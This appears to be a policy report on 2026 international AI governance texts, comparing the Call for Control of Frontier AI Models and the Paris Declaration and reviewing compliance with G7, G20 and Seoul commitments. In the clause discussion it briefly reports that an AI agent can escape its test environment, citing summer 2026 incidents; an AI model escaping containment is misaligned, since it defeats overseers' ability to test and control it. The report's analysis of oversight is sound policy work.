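Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre drafted the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models outside any forum where the United States or China could refuse it. They launched it on 21 September 2026, three days before President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. Some press reports mistook its 22 signatures for 22 countries.

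The organisers wanted rules and oversight that would let people keep using AI, according to Infocom, a Greek outlet that relays Politico. They chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in its development. Stubb said that he and Støre did not take a doom-laden view of AI. He thought its benefits could far outweigh its harms if people used it properly, but he worried about biological weapons made with its help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems used in lethal attacks.

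There was probably also a tactical reason not to call for a pause. Stubb hoped to bring in both the United States and China, and argued that some guardrails would serve both. Calling for a pause would have made it nearly impossible to bring them in, and might have lost several of the leaders who did sign.

The organisers left the form of the proposed institution open for a similar reason. Stubb's "personal preference" was for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. But he explains in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* that he didn't want anyone to reject the idea merely because it came under the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, since he considers both more focused than the UN.

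The two drafters made concessions to states that had not signed and perhaps never would. Leaving the institution's form open was a small concession, because governments would have had to negotiate it anyway. Leaving out a pause was a larger one, at least for anyone who thinks that testing and reporting cannot keep up with the technology. The coalition's text still has more content than the New Delhi Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed and which contains no request for anyone to test a model.

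The Call's most obvious weakness was the absence of Britain, France, India, Italy, Japan and Poland, as well as the two largest AI powers. Britain's absence is puzzling because, according to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, less than three weeks after the G7 summary, France hosted the signing of its own coalition text. The first lists of signatories had six countries. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch and French copies both include "verification"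 among the priorities.

Four of the nine countries belong to the G7, so France got part of what it had failed to get there. Three of them (Britain, France and Japan) had not signed the Call seven weeks earlier. This text was probably easier for them to sign because the signatories do not propose an international institution and they leave safety standards to "competent national authorities", which fits Japan's view that states may oversee models in different ways.

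The table sorts the main clauses by how much they commit the signatories to do.

| Clause | Who acts | Strength | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Firm | No format or deadline |
| Build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Firm | Only operations "within their control" |
| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Governments | Firm | Only concerns about "systemic risks", on reasonable grounds |
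| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation | All | Firm | Each national authority sets or recognises the standards |
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | All | Firm | No deadline |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All | Qualified | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Support testing by independent evaluators | Developers | Qualified | "Where appropriate", "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice |
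| Set up clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | Qualified | They are committed only to "working on" it |
| Share timely information on serious incidents | All | Acknowledgement | They "recognize the value" of better arrangements |
| Create a mechanism for cooperation on incidents | All | Acknowledgement | They see value in exploring "whether" one would help |
| Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Governments | Acknowledgement | They "recognize the need" |
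| Deal with the removal of models' safeguards | Developers | Acknowledgement | They acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it |

The clause on shutting models down is probably the strongest new one. It covers training and internal use, whereas the Call requested testing before deployment. An AI agent can escape its test environment long before release, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. The words "within their control" matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

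The clause on whistleblowers is the governments' most concrete promise, because a reader can check in a year whether each of the nine has opened a channel for them.

The text promises independent evaluation twice, more weakly the second time. All the signatories promise both compliance with safety standards and "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Two paragraphs later, the developers promise to support such evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and consistently with existing practices. A company that does not admit outside evaluators today could cite the second promise to justify continuing to refuse. Outsiders do not know who asked for these qualifiers, but it is hard to imagine that a government needed them.

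The declaration's text on incident reporting is similarly weaker in its details than in its opening commitment. The third part opens by committing the signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but they then only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a mechanism would help and what its scope could be. France had asked the G7 for a group to do this work, and even its own coalition would only consider whether to have one.

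Several of the declaration's promises commit "policy makers, researchers and developers", although no research body is listed as a signatory. The declaration mentions the urgency of immediate results but sets no deadlines.

### What the companies' signatures change

A government can normally speak only for companies in its own jurisdiction. France also had companies sign, which brought in three large American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, without the US government. The coalition therefore represents a much larger share of frontier development than the nine countries would alone. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

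Developers' signatures also make some commitments more precise. Only a developer can promise to build a shutdown mechanism or disclose what its model can do. Once it has signed, it can no longer object that governments wrote the text without understanding the technology, and journalists and customers can hold it to what it promised.

But a company's signature is no substitute for its government's. In June 2026 Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. A similar order later could stop Anthropic from giving British or French evaluators the access that the declaration encourages, even if the company wanted to. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for some foreign countries or companies, so the states most likely to join a coalition may also depend on Washington for access.

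Letting companies sign also blurs their role with that of governments. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to laboratories like his, because citizens should make the rules. In Paris, the companies signed the same text as the governments. A host that wants company signatures would do better to settle the governments' duties first, then ask developers to list their own promises separately. With that separation, the evaluation clause might have kept a single meaning.

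The White House had already tried that division. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed its voluntary accord on superintelligence. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the accord asks companies for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accepted outside scrutiny in both texts, although neither is enforceable.

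### Whether coalitions are worth forming

The best argument for coalitions is that they preserve content that a reluctant major state would remove, such as the Call's request for mandatory testing. There is also some evidence that they attract further support. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and urged member states to explore the institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Paris signatories cited the Call, and Britain, France and Japan stayed outside one coalition but joined another within seven weeks.

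That movement is less impressive on closer inspection. Only five of the Call's 20 original countries signed in Paris, though many may not have been at the meeting. The Paris text also dropped the institution and the word "mandatory". The second coalition seems to have gained important members by asking for less, as happens in larger forums too. Unlike the Call, the Paris text doesn't invite later signatories, at least in the Dutch copy.

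A coalition can provide a model even for states that refuse to sign. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the United States is ending up with many of the same guardrails as Europe. The White House accord partly supports her claim, since its request for independent audits or evaluations resembles the one in the Call eight days earlier. But nothing suggests that the Americans copied the Call, and both may have been reacting to the same incidents.

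The main argument against coalitions is that they leave out the states whose conduct matters most. The coalition calculation for the five invented states showed how quickly this can cancel out the benefit of a strong text. The United States and China resumed official AI talks without a coalition's help in May 2026, after a gap since 2024, and agreed in September on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions, this bilateral deal and the UN's processes as three parallel efforts that might eventually meet at the UN. For now, the channel includes the two governments missing from the Call but does not obviously provide the testing that the Call includes.

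Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a different criticism. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This is a fair challenge to the Call's European signatories, who have binding AI law and can enforce it without US consent. But states can enforce their laws while they negotiate, and many of the Call's signatories have no comparable law.

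Critics also fear that coalitions harden rival blocs. A government that feels isolated may hold its position more firmly or gather its own supporters. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position. The United States is also gathering supporters. In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which he said treated AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily that of restriction, according to *US rejects global AI governance* (Prokerala, 2026).

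Helberg spoke three months before the Call's launch, so the dates do not support the idea that the Call provoked this. Three countries signed both the Call and the American-led San Francisco Declaration, so the signatories do not form two closed camps. The absence of the major powers is a much better reason for doubt than the fear of blocs.

Drafters can make it easier for a state to sign later by letting it meet a clause through its own arrangements. The United States already asks its companies for independent audits or evaluations. It might accept a sentence such as "Governments will ask frontier developers for independent evaluation, through national arrangements of their choice", which mentions neither global governance nor a new body. The drafters should put the proposal for an international institution in a paragraph for states to endorse separately, so that a government that rejects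 the institution can still endorse the clause on evaluation.

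## What states did after signing

At the start of December 2026, the Paris Declaration was less than a month old, so it was too early to know whether its signatories would keep to it. The record of earlier texts gives drafters some idea of how much compliance to expect.

### Five questions for every clause

Nobody can embarrass a government over a promise that outsiders cannot check. A drafter can test each clause with five questions:

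1. Who has to act?
2. What exactly do they have to do?
3. By what date?
4. What will outsiders be able to see if they have done it?
5. Which body will follow up?

In their June 2025 statement on AI, issued at Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders promised to sustain "investments in AI adoption programs for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) and to support access to computing power.

| Question | Answer for this clause |
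|---|---|
| Who? | Each G7 member |
| What? | Keep investing, but the leaders gave no amount, so a small programme counts |
| By when? | No date |
| Visible result? | Budgets and programmes, with no figure to compare them against |
| Follow-up? | No official body, though a volunteer group at the University of Toronto keeps score |

The leaders could have written this instead:

> Each G7 member will publish by 1 June 2026 how much computing time it paid for on behalf of small companies in 2025, and the OECD will compile the figures.

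This version passes all five questions, yet a member could comply by publishing a figure of zero. The questions only establish whether anyone will be able to judge compliance with a clause. Drafters have to decide separately whether the action is worth asking for.

The G7 set up an official follow-up to its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. Companies answer a questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered the questionnaire, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not.

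### How researchers score the G7 and G20

The G7 Research Group, the volunteers in Toronto, has published compliance reports since 1996. Its analysts select some of each summit's promises and use public sources to score every member on each one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The analysts convert an average score S into a percentage:

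> P = 50 × (S + 1)

A government that starts work on everything and finishes nothing therefore scores 50 per cent.

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) report in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* that average compliance for Kananaskis was 80 per cent. The four previous summits had averaged between 90 and 96 per cent. Across 20 promises and eight members (the EU counts as one), members fully complied in only 106 of 160 cases, partly complied in 45 and failed in nine.

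Two of the 20 promises were about AI, and both scored 88 per cent. One was the clause on small companies, where Japan and the United States got partial marks and everyone else got full marks. The other was a promise to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains. Neither covers testing models or reporting incidents. Scott reports in *G7 France* that the G7 made 70 technology commitments that year and that just over two-thirds concerned AI. The analysts therefore scored only two of about 47 AI commitments.

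The G20 figures come from a sister group that uses the same method. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, give an average compliance score of 70 per cent for 13 of the 174 promises made in Rio. None of the 13 was about AI. The closest was a promise to work with digital platforms on transparency, which scored 79 per cent.

These averages probably overstate compliance with the declarations, because the G20 group prefers to score promises that it can measure and that members can at least partly fulfil within a year. It is therefore less likely to score the vaguest and slowest promises.

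### Promises that states would have kept anyway

A high score may also mean that a government promised what it already planned to do. Downs and colleagues raised this problem for treaties. The G7 and G20 scores cannot resolve it, because analysts record what a member did after the summit, not what it would have done without one.

The wording of the Kananaskis promises allows a rough check. In four of the 20, the leaders used "reiterate", "sustain" or "continue" to say they were carrying on with something. Those four average 88 per cent, and the other 16 average 79. This gap fits the objection, but four promises are far too few to settle the matter. A better test would compare G7 members with similar countries that made no promise. If South Korea and Australia increased their support for small companies just as much, the G7 clause probably made little difference.

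Governments do not always keep even modest promises, though, and a new government can drop its predecessor's plans. The United States scored 27 per cent on the Rio declaration, the lowest of any G20 member, and failed outright on eight of the 13 promises. President Biden's government had agreed to the text two months before it left office, leaving President Trump's to carry it out.

### A report and a network

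The Bletchley summit of 2023 led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the safeguards work. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) credits the summit with leading to the report, probably rightly, since governments had no comparable review of frontier AI before.

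It is harder to show that the report changed anything. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Britain released the 2026 edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, where the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented it. Singh and colleagues point out that the declaration governments endorsed there does not contain the word "safety". The report therefore seems to have had little influence on the declaration's wording, though it may still have informed officials working on other things.

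Singh and colleagues also describe a "Bletchley effect", in which several countries set up AI safety institutes. Britain announced its own a week before the summit, so the declaration cannot have caused that decision. The approaching summit may well have prompted it, because hosts like to have something to announce.

At Bletchley, countries and companies also agreed that governments would test new models before release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 companies' public disclosures up to the end of 2024, about a year after the summit, and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

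The network of safety institutes has a clearer link to a declaration. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul called for international cooperation between the institutes, which founded the network that November. Its *Mission Statement* sets out their plan to work together on "AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes then changed their priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

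The network is still producing work, including a list of practices and open questions for automated testing (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US centre, so the United States has remained involved, and the more neutral name may have helped. Better measurement is useful for safety whatever the network is called. But the Seoul leaders had asked for cooperation on safety, and checking only whether a network exists would miss how far its stated purpose has moved from that.

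### What companies did about their Seoul promises

Sixteen AI companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would identify severe risks and what it would do about them. This promise passes the first four questions of the checklist. No official body followed up on it, but several independent groups did.

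Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Six have published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung are borderline because IBM published a summary of its existing practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. This is why some researchers count six defaulters and others count eight, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) does.

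The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have written one without publishing it, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In November 2026, Mistral made new promises by signing the Paris Declaration. A host that wants companies to sign a declaration could first ask each one to show that it has kept its earlier promises.

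Seoul did not cause all twelve frameworks. Several companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and that timing is hard to explain without the promise made at Seoul. The more recent updates have another likely cause, since the EU and California now have rules that refer to these documents.

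The frameworks commit companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers work for SaferAI, a group that helped write one of the twelve frameworks, and they call their standard aspirational. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

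Many of the frameworks contain the same qualifiers that diplomats use, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. The researchers scored only the documents, so a careful company with a short framework could score lower than a company that ignores its own detailed one.

The most demanding of the Seoul promises was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, which can leave the promise with little force. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the cyber thresholds in the company's draft framework, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds.

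By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers include prominent advocates. This is a reason to be cautious about its grades, but less of a reason to doubt the retreat on pausing, because readers can compare the companies' old and new policies.

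California now fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

### What followed New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration contains very little that can be checked after signing. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes governments for including no accountability mechanism and for not mentioning the UN's scientific panel or Global Dialogue, either of which could have followed up on the declaration.

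Most of the summit's other results were separate initiatives, which Singh and colleagues list:

- Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages.
- Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary charter on access to AI resources.
- India launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI.
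- A working group proposed a shared repository of safety tests for developing countries.

Anthropic had been publishing usage data since February 2025, so it had to do little new to keep the first of these promises, while a small developer with no such programme would have to do more. At the end of April 2026, Singh and colleagues were still asking whether the Commons would be useful or would join a "growing catalogue of well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives".

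They also say the summit catalysed over $200 billion in investment announcements. Companies often save announcements for a big event, so much of this money would probably have gone to the same projects even without the summit or the declaration.

The easiest result to check is India's target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by the end of 2026, because it has an actor, a number and a date. But it is a domestic plan in which the declaration's other endorsers have no part.

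### Whether precise clauses do better

The most detailed promise in the Kananaskis scores ranked last, even though a breach of a precise promise is easier to see. The leaders said they would develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria, stronger traceability and an assessment of the effects on markets. No member fully complied, and the average score was 31 per cent. All eight members got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any conservation programme would satisfy.

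The Seoul results show the opposite pattern. Most companies kept the precise promise to publish a framework, while several of the leading ones retreated from the looser promise about pausing. But publishing a document is easy, while a company that pauses could lose its lead. Differences in how hard the promises were to keep could explain both the G7 and the Seoul results, even if the wording had no effect.

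Vague promises are also easier to mark as kept. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to the White House, and the average was 53 per cent. For the vaguest clauses, they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Even with written criteria, two scorers working separately agreed on only 76 per cent of the scores, and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

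A low score can also be misleading. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives their average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe in public.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies might comply more if they turned vague commitments into concrete controls, because those are easier to follow. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

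The existing evidence is not enough to show whether precision improves compliance. To find out, researchers would have to rate each clause for precision and difficulty before the follow-up period starts, then compare clauses of equal difficulty. Until someone does that, the better argument for a precise clause is that readers can tell when a government has broken it.
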